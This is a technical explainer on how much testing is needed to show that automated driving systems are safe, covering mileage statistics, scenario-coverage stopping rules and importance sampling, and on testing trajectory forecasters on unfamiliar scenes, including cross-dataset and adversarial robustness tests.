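
### The same argument in miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road testing, counting miles instead of encounters. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

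That is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how many to show that the cars are better than human drivers when their true failure rate is 20 per cent lower. The second of these calculations is for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

| Evidence sought, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
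|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20 per cent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. The other two rows do use the bell curve, but it is a fair approximation there because their calculations assume nearly 100 failures.

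Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the smallest of the figures for deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's Phoenix service, describes a death during those miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that death is counted regardless of fault and was the only one, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

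More frequent harms are easier to measure. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20 per cent difference.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone. Simulation helps, but it may not be enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the driving distance required to demonstrate safety into a number of scenarios and compares it with the number a developer could feasibly simulate. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer could simulate only about a tenth of the required scenarios.

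### Looking for kinds of situation that have not turned up

A team can learn little from a failure rate about whether it knows of every kind of situation. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treated this question as a coupon collector's problem in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* A collector buys packets that each contain one random picture from a set, and wants to know how many it will take to complete the set. Here the packets are recorded encounters and the pictures are scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking.

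Nobody knows how many scenario types exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore added one hypothetical undiscovered type to the list of known types, gave it a probability, and scaled down the other probabilities to make room. They then simulated collecting scenarios thousands of times and noted how many encounters it took for 95 per cent of the runs to find every type. A team that has recorded more encounters than that without finding a new type can stop collecting.

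With 15 known highway types and an imaginary one of probability 1 in 10,000, the answer was 29,966 samples. With 45 known types it was 30,312. Both are almost the same as the 29,956 failure-free tests, because the collector will usually find all the other types before one that is much rarer, and the chance of missing that one in n samples is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The number rises slowly if several types are equally rare: ten types of probability 1 in 10,000 take about 52,750 samples. In a city example with fifteen rare types, Hauer and colleagues needed 47,876.

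The numbers match, but the evidence differs because the 29,966 samples are recordings of traffic in which the planner need not have driven. They support a claim about the list of scenario types, but Hauer and colleagues leave open how many tests each type needs.

The method also considers unseen types one at a time. A thousand unseen types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would all fall below the limit, yet together they would make up 1 per cent of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of work with Alan Turing, deals with that total. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula:

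share of future encounters of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

The share of future encounters that will be of a type not yet seen is about N₁/N, where N is the number of recorded encounters and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 40 of 20,000 recorded encounters are of a type seen only once, that share is about 40/20,000, or 0.2 per cent.

This is because exactly 40 of the 20,000 recordings are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 19,999, so the next encounter should have about a 40 in 20,000 chance of being new. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out that this estimate is biased. The argument strictly applies to a collection with one recording fewer, so on average the estimate is slightly too high, but with 20,000 recordings the excess is at most 0.005 percentage points.

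The team can combine this result with its limit on failures. If the team wants fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, and 1 in 500 encounters will be of an unseen type, the planner can fail in only fewer than 5 per cent of those unfamiliar encounters, even if it never fails in the others. The team has to test the planner on unfamiliar scenes to find out whether it generalises that well.

The same formula also covers types that the team has seen too rarely. The share of future encounters whose type has appeared exactly k times is about (k + 1) × Nₖ₊₁ / N. If 30 types appear exactly twice, then about 2 × 30/20,000, or 0.3 per cent, of future encounters will belong to types with only one recorded example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this idea for machine-learning systems that process sensor data. It estimates how much of a system's future use will fall in conditions with fewer examples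 than a chosen minimum, which can indicate when the system should abstain.

Like any coverage measure, the estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations into types. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share of tag and category pairings would be zero for the motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues analysed, although none of the tags covers the weather.

### How driving breaks the assumptions

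All these calculations assume that the tests or recordings are independent random draws from the traffic the car will meet. The failure limit also assumes that the planner does not change. Real programmes violate these assumptions in several ways, which usually makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Traffic differs between cities, so if a team has tested only in Phoenix, its 29,956 passes put no limit on the failure rate in a city with trams and snow. Lists of scenario types have the same limitation. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recording in flat country is unlikely to reveal the situations common in mountains, so a team can satisfy their stopping rule without having recorded any of those situations.

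Strictly, the count of failure-free tests returns to zero with each update to the planner, because retraining a network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the intended change. A team can repeat its simulated tests overnight, but not its road miles. By Clubic's figures, Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. A software version in service for only those three months would have fewer than a fifth of the miles that Kalra and Paddock's best case requires.

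An update can also make an old test irrelevant. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lane into a gap between two others and leaves too little room. A more cautious version of the software might not change lane at all under the same starting conditions, so the test would no longer show how the car behaves in a gap.

Repeated recordings of one event are not independent tests. Suppose a lorry sheds its load and ten test cars drive past within a minute. The team has ten recordings but has learned little more than it would have from one. If all the team's 29,956 tests came in groups of ten near-copies, they would count as about 3,000 independent tests and would support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. The motorway study shows how easily this can happen, because it treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and so used the same stretch of traffic many times.

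Duplicate recordings also distort the Good–Turing estimate. If a second car had recorded 20 of the 40 one-off encounters, their types would appear twice, and the estimated unseen share would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, even though the team had learned nothing new about the road. Grouping recordings by event, place and time, and counting the groups instead, corrects this.

Teams sometimes estimate how often a rare combination of conditions occurs by multiplying the probabilities of each condition, instead of collecting data on the combination. This also assumes that the conditions are independent of each other. If low sun affects 5 per cent of driving and stationary queues affect 2 per cent, multiplying gives 0.1 per cent for both together. But on a westbound commuter road, the queues form in the evening, when the sun is low and straight ahead, so the two coincide more often than that.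 *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* makes this point about ISO 21448, noting that the conditions that trigger failures generally depend on the scenario and that a safety argument has to allow for this.

### Testing dangerous encounters more often

Most random encounters are easy, so random testing spends nearly all its runs on situations that any planner would pass. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally no better than random testing. Importance sampling reduces the waste. The team deliberately runs dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic, then corrects for having done so:

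estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th test, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the planner fails it and 0 otherwise. The situation in that test has probability p(xᵢ) in real traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test programme. If the team runs a situation 100 times as often as it occurs in real traffic, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the faulty planner, which collides when the shortest gap, the highest relative speed and heavy rain coincide, does so in 1 of 100,000 real cut-ins, spread evenly over the 60 grid combinations that meet those conditions. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a team needs about 96 failures to measure the rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 9.6 million random cut-ins. If the team instead draws evenly from all 7,200 combinations in the grid, 1 test in 120 ends in a collision, and 96 failures take about 11,520 runs.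 To correct for the oversampling, each failure gets a weight of 120/100,000, or 0.0012. The estimated rate is then 96 × 0.0012/11,520, which is the correct 1 in 100,000, from about 1/833 as many runs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced testing further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They used recorded human driving to train simulated vehicles that chose when to make a hostile manoeuvre near the car under test. Dangerous moments are so rare that the vehicles would have learned little from ordinary training, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, while software added the simulated vehicles to the traffic the car perceived. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in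 ordinary traffic.

These savings depend on the assumed traffic distribution p. If the dangerous cut-in really happens once in 20,000 rather than once in 100,000, every weight is five times too small, and so is the estimated failure rate. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The team can correct the error by reweighting the old results with better traffic data, without running the tests again.

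A failure region that the test programme never samples is harder to detect. If the shortest gap in the tests is 20 metres, q is zero for the 15-metre cut-in and the collision adds nothing to the sum. The estimate may then be zero, with no sign that anything is missing. If q is very small there but not zero, most test programmes will miss the region and report too low a rate, while a few will hit it and report one that is much too high. A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests, perhaps a tenth, from ordinary traffic. With a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and the zero-failure formula can be applied to the ordinary tests as a separate check.

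Failure search looks only for failures and does not estimate how often they occur. Pretschner and colleagues propose a heuristic search in simulation within each scenario type. In such a search, the software runs some cut-ins, scores each by how close the cars came, and then tries variations on the closest calls. For the faulty planner, the search would move towards shorter gaps and higher relative speeds, and could find a collision in far fewer runs than random testing.

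A failure on the 200th run of a search does not mean that the car fails once in 200 encounters, because the search selects for dangerous scenarios. Finding no failures is also only weak evidence that the car is safe. A search can concentrate on one moderately dangerous region and miss a worse one, especially if the danger score changes abruptly. It works well to find candidate regions with a search and then use importance sampling to measure how much each adds to the failure rate.

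A deeper objection to concentrating on hard cases is that a system that copes with a difficult situation may fail in an easier version of it, contrary to what testers usually assume. Sifakis (2026) raises this objection in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, citing simulation experiments on four open autopilots. In these experiments, success in a difficult situation did not guarantee success after the testers removed some of the other vehicles or relaxed the timing. A team testing a learned planner therefore can't skip the easy cases, which is another reason to draw some tests from ordinary traffic.

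### Whether an adequate stopping rule exists

Practitioners seem to have no agreed rule for when to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees combined written requirements, coverage and performance measures, and engineering experience. Two said time and resources also influence how much testing they do. One company releases in stages, with a mileage target for each. Another interviewee treated certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. None described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient.

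The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts. Interviews also cannot rule out that some company has such a method. Even so, the coupon-collector rule had been published seven years earlier, and no interviewee described it or anything similar as established practice. Two did describe a similar but informal approach, in which a team continues until it has enough driving data and the car keeps behaving as expected as the miles accumulate. A Good–Turing estimate, recalculated each month, would quantify part of that judgement.

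Sifakis argues that no adequate coverage criteria exist for AI drivers, because a neural network has nothing like a program's branches for testers to count. He considers simulated mileage worthless as a criterion unless the developer can explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones. He adds that there are so many possible scenarios that even a very large amount of random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence.

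The argument about simulated miles is sound, since it amounts to requiring that p in the reweighting formula be known. The argument from the number of scenarios is weaker, because the zero-failure limit treats the planner as a black box and doesn't depend on how many scenarios there are. Random testing is impractical because the target is so strict. Sifakis wants around one failure per 100 million hours. Demonstrating that would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 100 cars.

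Several researchers have proposed criteria of the kind he finds missing. De Gelder and colleagues measure how well recorded scenarios cover the operating domain, and Hauer and colleagues offer a stopping rule for scenario types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the coupon-collector model to categories of motorway scenario. But all of these methods need a threshold that must be set outside the method. Hauer and colleagues, for example, say that the probability of the undiscovered type is difficult to choose in advance.

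Sifakis is therefore right that no existing criterion alone can establish that a learned planner is safe, but a team can still calculate much about what its tests support. The missing thresholds depend partly on how much risk the public will accept, which no statistical method can settle. Until authorities set them, a manufacturer can make its claim checkable by fixing the failure limit, the confidence level, the list of scenario types and the source of its traffic data before testing.

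## Testing the forecaster on scenes unlike its training data

If 1 in 500 encounters will be of a type missing from the recordings, a team has to test how its software performs in unfamiliar scenes. The trajectory forecaster is a good place to start, because the team can score its forecasts against recorded traffic without a simulator or a test track.

The team can test the forecaster in four ways, listed in rough order of effort: try it on another organisation's dataset, keep certain combinations of familiar elements out of the training data, alter recorded scenes, and search for the small changes in observed motion that most worsen its forecasts.

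### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Several companies have published large collections of recorded traffic, so a team can train a forecaster on one and test it on another. Researchers call the test zero-shot if the forecaster has had no training on the second dataset. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) ran zero-shot tests from Argoverse 2 (about 250,000 scenarios) to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (576,000) and from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

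The researchers compared three forecasters. QCNet, the largest, has 7.6 million parameters. It encodes each road user in that road user's own coordinate frame, so rotating or shifting the whole scene does not change its forecasts relative to the traffic. Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million parameters and uses the coordinate frame of the one road user whose path counts towards the score. EP, the researchers' own design, has 345,000 parameters. It describes paths and lanes as polynomials, smooth curves with a few coefficients, while the other two use long lists of points. A smooth curve cannot follow every jitter in the recorded positions, so EP has less opportunity to learn from measurement noise.

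The two datasets set different forecasting tasks, so Yao and colleagues first gave them a common format.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed history | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Forecast | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Lane boundaries | everywhere | missing inside junctions | left out |
| Road users to forecast | 1 | up to 8, some only partly observed | 1, fully observed |
| May include the recording car | no | yes | no |

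A Waymo scenario lasts only 9.1 seconds, so a history of 5 seconds leaves 4.1 seconds to forecast. Waymo's scenes contain more lanes and map points, and QCNet ran out of memory while training on them. The researchers therefore limited QCNet, but no other model, to the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest the ego vehicle.

All the models did much worse on Argoverse 2 after training on Waymo. With six predicted paths, QCNet's minADE rose by 0.351 metres, or 102 per cent, and EP's by 0.252 metres, or 70 per cent. The final displacement error, minFDE, rose by 74 per cent for QCNet, 65 per cent for Forecast-MAE and 49 per cent for EP. QCNet's coordinate frames did not prevent its errors from rising, because the Argoverse scenes differ from Waymo's in far more than position and orientation.

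When EP predicted a single path, its minADE fell by 0.022 metres when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 0.643 metres when it moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Waymo, the larger dataset, to produce more robust forecasters.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the common format may have made Waymo's task too easy. The makers of both datasets picked moments just before someone brakes, accelerates or turns. In Waymo's original format, that moment comes after 1.1 seconds. The common format starts the forecast after 5 seconds, when much of the manoeuvre may already be over, leaving the forecaster to train on easy cases. Yao's team checked this by comparing the recorded paths with a forecast of driving straight on at constant speed. The paths strayed further from that forecast when it began at 1.1 seconds than when it began at 5.

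Their other explanation is that Waymo's recorded positions are less noisy than Argoverse's, and a forecaster may transfer more easily from noisy data to clean data than the reverse. The researchers leave open which explanation is right and ran no experiment to find out.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Yao and colleagues compare a forecaster's error on the new dataset with its error on the old one, so a forecaster can appear to generalise poorly just because the new dataset is harder. The last column below gives a fairer baseline, the error of the same design when trained on Argoverse 2 itself.

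| minADE, six paths | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.344 m | 0.695 m | 0.400 m |
| EP | 0.359 m | 0.611 m | 0.491 m |

EP's error increased by 0.252 metres, but 0.132 metres of that would have occurred even with training on Argoverse 2, which leaves 0.120 metres for unfamiliarity. For QCNet, the same subtraction leaves 0.295 of 0.351 metres, although the limit on scene size may explain some of that. When EP predicts a single path, comparing it with a version trained on the test dataset reverses the asymmetry. EP trained on Argoverse 2 is 39 per cent worse on Waymo than EP trained on Waymo, while EP trained on Waymo is 26 per cent worse on Argoverse 2 than EP trained on Argoverse 2. These figures are rough, because the Argoverse-trained models come from an earlier study with a different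 forecast length. But they suggest that the larger dataset was better for training than it first appeared.

A team can avoid the problem by training a second forecaster on the new data, as *COTTA* (2026) does. It applies a forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 to 20,739 scenarios from the South Korean cities of Daejeon and Sejong, and compares it with one trained only on the Korean data.

A single pair of datasets is also a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They used a separate network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, then measured how well the summaries from one dataset approximated those from another. Forecasting error tended to be larger when the match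 was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed exactly). A team with some recordings from a new city could therefore estimate how badly its forecaster will do there before testing it.

How well two datasets match depends on which one stands in for the other. The mismatch score is 358 when Waymo's data stand in for nuScenes, a smaller dataset from Boston and Singapore, and 36,602 when nuScenes stands in for Waymo. Forecasters trained on city traffic also did worse on motorways than those trained on motorway traffic did in cities, even though motorway traffic is easier to forecast for a model trained on it.

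Waymo was one of the best datasets to train on in this study, contrary to what Yao and colleagues found. The observed history varied in length between datasets here, so Waymo's difficult moments probably stayed in the period the model had to forecast. That would fit the suggestion that the common format had made Waymo's forecasting task too easy, but the studies also differ in forecast length and model size.

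A cross-dataset test shows how much accuracy a forecaster may lose in a new place, but the streets, driving customs, sensors, map format and choice of scenes all change at once, so the team can't tell from the total loss which of them caused it. The result also depends on how different the datasets are. *MoCAR* (2026), for example, tests transfer from Argoverse 2 to its predecessor, Argoverse 1, which is probably a smaller change than going from American to Korean streets.

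### Holding out combinations of familiar elements

A team can create unfamiliar scenes by removing chosen combinations from the training data and testing on them, while keeping the sensors, cities and map format the same. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) did this with about 500,000 road-user paths from the Waymo dataset.

Each path has two descriptions, both based only on the observed history. The "ego" description covers the road user's own situation, such as its speed, its lane and the distance to the next stop sign. The "social" description covers its relation to others, such as who is ahead or crossing, how fast the gap is shrinking, and how close they would come to reaching the same point at the same time. Software sorted each kind of description into 11 groups, which makes 121 possible combinations for each type of road user.

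The researchers prepared two tests. In the closed-world test, the training data contained both halves of every combination, but never together. For example, it might have included cars approaching a stop sign and cars with a cyclist crossing from the right, but no car in both situations. In the open-world test, at least one half of each combination was absent from the training data.

The researchers deliberately held out difficult groups of scenes, so the test scenes were harder as well as less familiar. To separate the two effects, they sorted scenes by how badly a simple motion filter forecast them and gave each difficulty class equal weight. By this measure, the scenes in each test were about 20 per cent harder than the familiar ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a difference between the tests.

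The forecaster was a reduced version of a model called MTR. Its average error was 5.0 per cent higher in the closed-world test than on familiar scenes, and 14.7 per cent higher in the open-world test. Each figure averages three measures, and most of the increase in error came late in the forecast. In the closed-world test, the average distance from the true path rose by only 0.2 per cent, but the distance at the end of the forecast rose by 7.8 per cent.

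New combinations therefore did less harm than new elements, which suggests that the network can interpolate to some extent. But the test is mild, because each combination has only two parts and each group is broad enough that a held-out scene may closely resemble a training scene. The average could also hide a few combinations with very large errors.

Stoler and colleagues then added a set of small networks that the forecaster can combine differently for each kind of scene, and an extra training task in which it estimates how difficult the scene is. They report that the gaps fell from 5.0 to 2.8 per cent and from 14.7 to 11.5 per cent. However, they measured the new gaps from the original forecaster's error on familiar scenes, and the improved forecaster did better on those scenes too. Measured from the improved forecaster's own error on familiar scenes, the closed-world gap grew from 5.0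 to about 7 per cent, and the other gap fell from 14.7 to about 13 per cent. The final error on new combinations fell from 4.99 to 4.84 metres. The additions made the forecaster slightly better overall, but the closed-world results don't show that it generalises better.

### Changing the road or removing road users

Altering a recorded scene gives the team two versions that differ in one known respect, which makes a failure easier to explain. But it is hard to know what the right forecast would be in the altered version.

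Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, avoided this difficulty by counting only forecasts that left the road. They bent the road ahead of a car into a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples, and moved the traffic with it. A bend might be too sharp for the car's recorded speed, so they slowed the car where necessary to the highest speed at which its tyres would hold:

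v = √(μgR)

Here μ is the friction coefficient, which they set to 0.7, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a 50-metre radius, the limit is about 67 km/h.

On the original scenes, the three forecasters the researchers tested predicted paths that left the road in at most 2 per cent of cases. When the researchers searched for the worst bend for each scene, the rates rose to between 63 and 82 per cent. A simple rule that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road almost every time, so a car could have driven these roads. The researchers also found similar places on maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where one of the forecasters failed.

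The forecasters are now old, and the percentages are worst-case results, not failure rates in ordinary traffic. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeated the test on newer models and averaged over different bends. On Argoverse 2, the off-road score of Wayformer, the forecaster in the closed-loop experiments by Bouzidi and colleagues, rose from 0.68 on the original roads to 4.16 on the altered ones. AutoBots' score rose from 0.30 to 1.19. Training Wayformer with an extra penalty for leaving the road reduced its scores to 0.28 and 1.69, but its score was still six times as high on the altered roads.

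The team can also keep the road unchanged and remove road users who should not matter. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each of a set of Waymo recordings and mark every road user who might influence the recording car's driver. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one of the five, on average only 13 per cent, and deleted the rest. They then ran several forecasters on the edited scenes. The predicted path of the recording car should not have changed.

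The average minADE rose by only 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the model, because some forecasts improved while others got worse. If the error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in another, the average stays the same, although each error has changed by 0.3 metres. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in each scene. This average was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. Most changes were below 0.1 metres, but a few reached 8 metres.

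Some of these changes may be correct. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that the labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the test removes them in groups. Removing one car from a row of parked cars may not affect how someone drives, but removing the whole row makes the street wider. The size of the change also depends on how many road users are deleted. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. One reason may be that almost empty streets are rare in the training data.

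These figures are four years old and come from earlier models, so a team needs to rerun the test on its own forecaster. Roelofs and colleagues published their labels for this purpose. Both kinds of test, bending and deletion, can expose only the weaknesses that someone has thought to look for.

### Searching for harmful changes to observed motion

In an adversarial test, software searches for the small changes to a nearby vehicle's observed path that most increase the forecast error, while keeping the path within what a real vehicle could do. *AdvDO* (2022) found that such changes raised the errors of every forecaster it tested. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes natural-looking observed paths that led to badly wrong forecasts, and a case in which smoothing the path before forecasting reduced their effect.

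The test shows whether the forecast depends heavily on details that the car's sensors may get wrong. It cannot show how often this will matter, because ordinary tracking errors are rarely in the direction that harms the forecast most. Adding random errors of the same size gives a useful comparison. If these do little harm, the weakness is mainly a security problem, but if they also spoil the forecast, the car will probably have trouble in everyday traffic.

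### How forecasts go wrong

Many of these failures may arise because forecasters can do well in training by extending past motion and paying little attention to the map. Bahari and colleagues suggest this after finding that past motion in their training data usually contained enough information to forecast the rest. For example, a car about to turn has often already begun to slow or steer. The researchers' bends removed that clue, and forecasts then tended to continue in the old direction.

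The same weakness appears in unaltered recordings. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* shows a car braking for a stop sign while the models forecast a steady speed, and a right turn that the models missed because it was not yet obvious from the car's past motion. Roelofs and colleagues found a related fault when they removed irrelevant vehicles. Some forecasts then ignored the road layout, which suggests that the networks had been using those vehicles to infer where the road was.

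A team can look for this reliance on past motion by sorting its test scenes with the measure that Yao and colleagues used:

d = (displacement along and across the initial heading) / (initial speed × forecast time)

A car that continues straight on at constant speed has d = (1, 0). A car that starts at 10 metres per second would cover 41 metres in 4.1 seconds if it kept that speed. If it instead ends up 20 metres ahead and 15 metres to the left, d is about (0.49, 0.37). If the forecaster does well near (1, 0) and badly elsewhere, it has probably learned to do little more than extend the car's past motion.

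A second weakness is that the true manoeuvre may be missing from all six paths. Training and scoring both tend to reward the closest path, so the forecaster need not cover every possible manoeuvre. Suppose almost every car at a junction goes straight on, and six straight paths at different speeds give an error of 0.4 metres for those cars and 8 metres for a car that turns. Replacing one of the six with a turn raises the error to 0.45 metres for cars going straight and lowers it to 1.5 metres for a car that turns. If fewer than about 1 car in 130 turns, leaving the turn out gives a lower average error. Roelofs and colleagues found that some of their largest errors arose this way, when deleting road users changed which manoeuvres the forecaster offered.

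Recent forecasters still miss often in unfamiliar cities. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot tests of nine models making 6-second forecasts. On nuScenes, even the best model predicted no path ending within 2 metres of the true position in 40 per cent of scenes. That figure is an upper limit on how often the model missed the manoeuvre itself, because a forecast of the correct turn at the wrong speed can also end more than 2 metres away.

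The forecaster may also include the true path but give it a low probability. minADE and minFDE ignore this, but a variant called Brier-minFDE adds a penalty:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the closest path. If a forecaster gave each of its six paths an equal share, the penalty would be 0.69. For Wayformer, trained in Pittsburgh and tested on nuScenes, the results of Zong and colleagues imply an average penalty of 0.68, so by this measure its probabilities were barely more useful than equal shares. They do not report its penalty on familiar data, so the move to new cities may not be the reason. In *LongComp* the penalty stayed at about 0.49 for familiar and unfamiliar combinations alike.

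An average penalty does not show whether a forecaster is undecided or often confident and wrong. The road-shape study provides some evidence of the second problem. Bahari and colleagues scored one model, LaneGCN, on its most probable path alone, and that path left the road in 66 per cent of the altered scenes. The six probabilities usually add up to 100 per cent even if all six paths are wrong, so a high value means only that the forecaster rates one path above the other five. To check for overconfidence, a team can collect all the paths given a probability of around 90 per cent and count how many proved correct, separately for familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

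Noise is harder to see in a single forecast. If two positions a tenth of a second apart are each accurate to within 5 centimetres, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by up to 1 metre per second. A network trained on noisy recordings learns to discount such errors, but one trained on clean recordings may treat them as real movement. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually assume perfect perception. The problem could therefore affect any forecaster trained on a published dataset and then used in a car.

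### Whether more data or physics solves the problem

More data of the same kind helps. Roelofs and colleagues trained one design on 10 to 80 per cent of the Waymo training set. With more data, its error fell and its forecasts changed less when irrelevant road users were removed. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training also helped. For one forecaster, this reduced the average change in forecasts from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and lowered the error on the original scenes.

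Size is a poor basis for choosing a training dataset when the forecaster has to work somewhere new. Westny and colleagues compared several rules for making that choice for each of their 24 test sets.

| Rule for choosing the training data | Choice was among the best three | Average excess error over the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar scenes | 83% | 21% |
| Closest average speed | 38% | 70% |
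| Largest dataset | 21% | 243% |
| Random | 13% | 667% |

The largest dataset was a much worse choice than the most similar one, partly because the 24 test sets include pedestrian areas and motorways, which differ greatly from the city streets in the largest datasets. The experiment also trained on only one dataset at a time, so it does not show what happens when a team adds new data to what it already has. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but it measures how unlikely new scenes are under a model of the whole scene, not the error of the model's forecast paths.

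A forecaster that does poorly in a new place can be trained further on data from there, but this can make it worse in the old place. Westny and colleagues found that the decline was generally larger when the two datasets differed more, though they had only 20 pairs to judge from.

The other proposed cure is to build in knowledge of how vehicles move. In the model by Zong and colleagues, a network estimates how quickly the car is turning and accelerating, and a standard set of equations converts these estimates into a path:

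rate of change of (x, y) = (v cos θ, v sin θ)

where v is the speed and θ the heading. This prevents the initial path from sliding sideways. The forecaster then adjusts the path using the surrounding traffic and map, so the final forecast need not obey the equations exactly. A second component tries to make the forecasts independent of local map details. During training it replaces half of the map features with random numbers and penalises any change in the forecast.

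The model had the lowest error in both zero-shot tests. After training on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh, it had a minADE of 0.897 metres on nuScenes, against 1.036 for Wayformer, the next best, an improvement of 13 per cent. After training on a tenth of Waymo's scenes, it had a minADE of 0.720 metres on nuPlan, against 0.745, an improvement of 3 per cent. Removing the physics component raised the error on nuScenes by about 0.16 metres, and removing the map component raised it by about 0.18 metres.

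Zong and colleagues do not report errors on familiar data, so their results can't show how much the physics reduces the loss of accuracy in a new city. A miss rate of 40 per cent on nuScenes suggests that much of the problem remains. Equations of motion rule out paths that no car could drive, but they can't predict whether a driver will turn left or right when both turns are physically possible. Adding simple rules does not guarantee an improvement either. In the same tests, a forecaster that switches between a network and a constant-speed rule had the largest error, 3.655 metres on nuScenes.

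EP's smooth curves, like the physics, helped by limiting the paths the forecaster could produce. EP lost less accuracy than QCNet when moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2, but its error still rose by 70 per cent. For now, a team has reason to use varied data and built-in structure, but neither replaces testing in the places where the car will drive.

### From symptoms to causes

The pattern of errors usually suggests a cause, which the team can then check with a more specific test.

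| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises on a new dataset, and a forecaster trained there has a similar error | Harder scenes | Compare the two forecasters at each level of difficulty |
| Error rises on a new dataset, but a forecaster trained there does well | Unfamiliar roads, behaviour, sensors or map format | Match the formats and noise levels, then test again |
| Each element is handled well alone, but certain combinations fail | Combinations missing from the training data | Count those combinations in the training data and hold out similar ones |
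| Forecasts go straight on at a bend or a stop sign | Reliance on past motion over the map | Bend the road, or sort scenes by how far the true path departs from constant speed |
| Forecasts leave the road after parked vehicles disappear | Use of other vehicles to infer where the road is | Remove the vehicles a few at a time and keep the map unchanged |
| All six paths show the same manoeuvre at different speeds | Missing modes | Count the different manoeuvres among the six paths at junctions |
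| One path is accurate but has a low probability | Poor or overconfident probabilities | Compare the stated probabilities with how often the paths prove correct |
| Forecasts jump after tiny changes in observed position | Sensitivity to noise | Add realistic sensor errors, then try smoothing the history |

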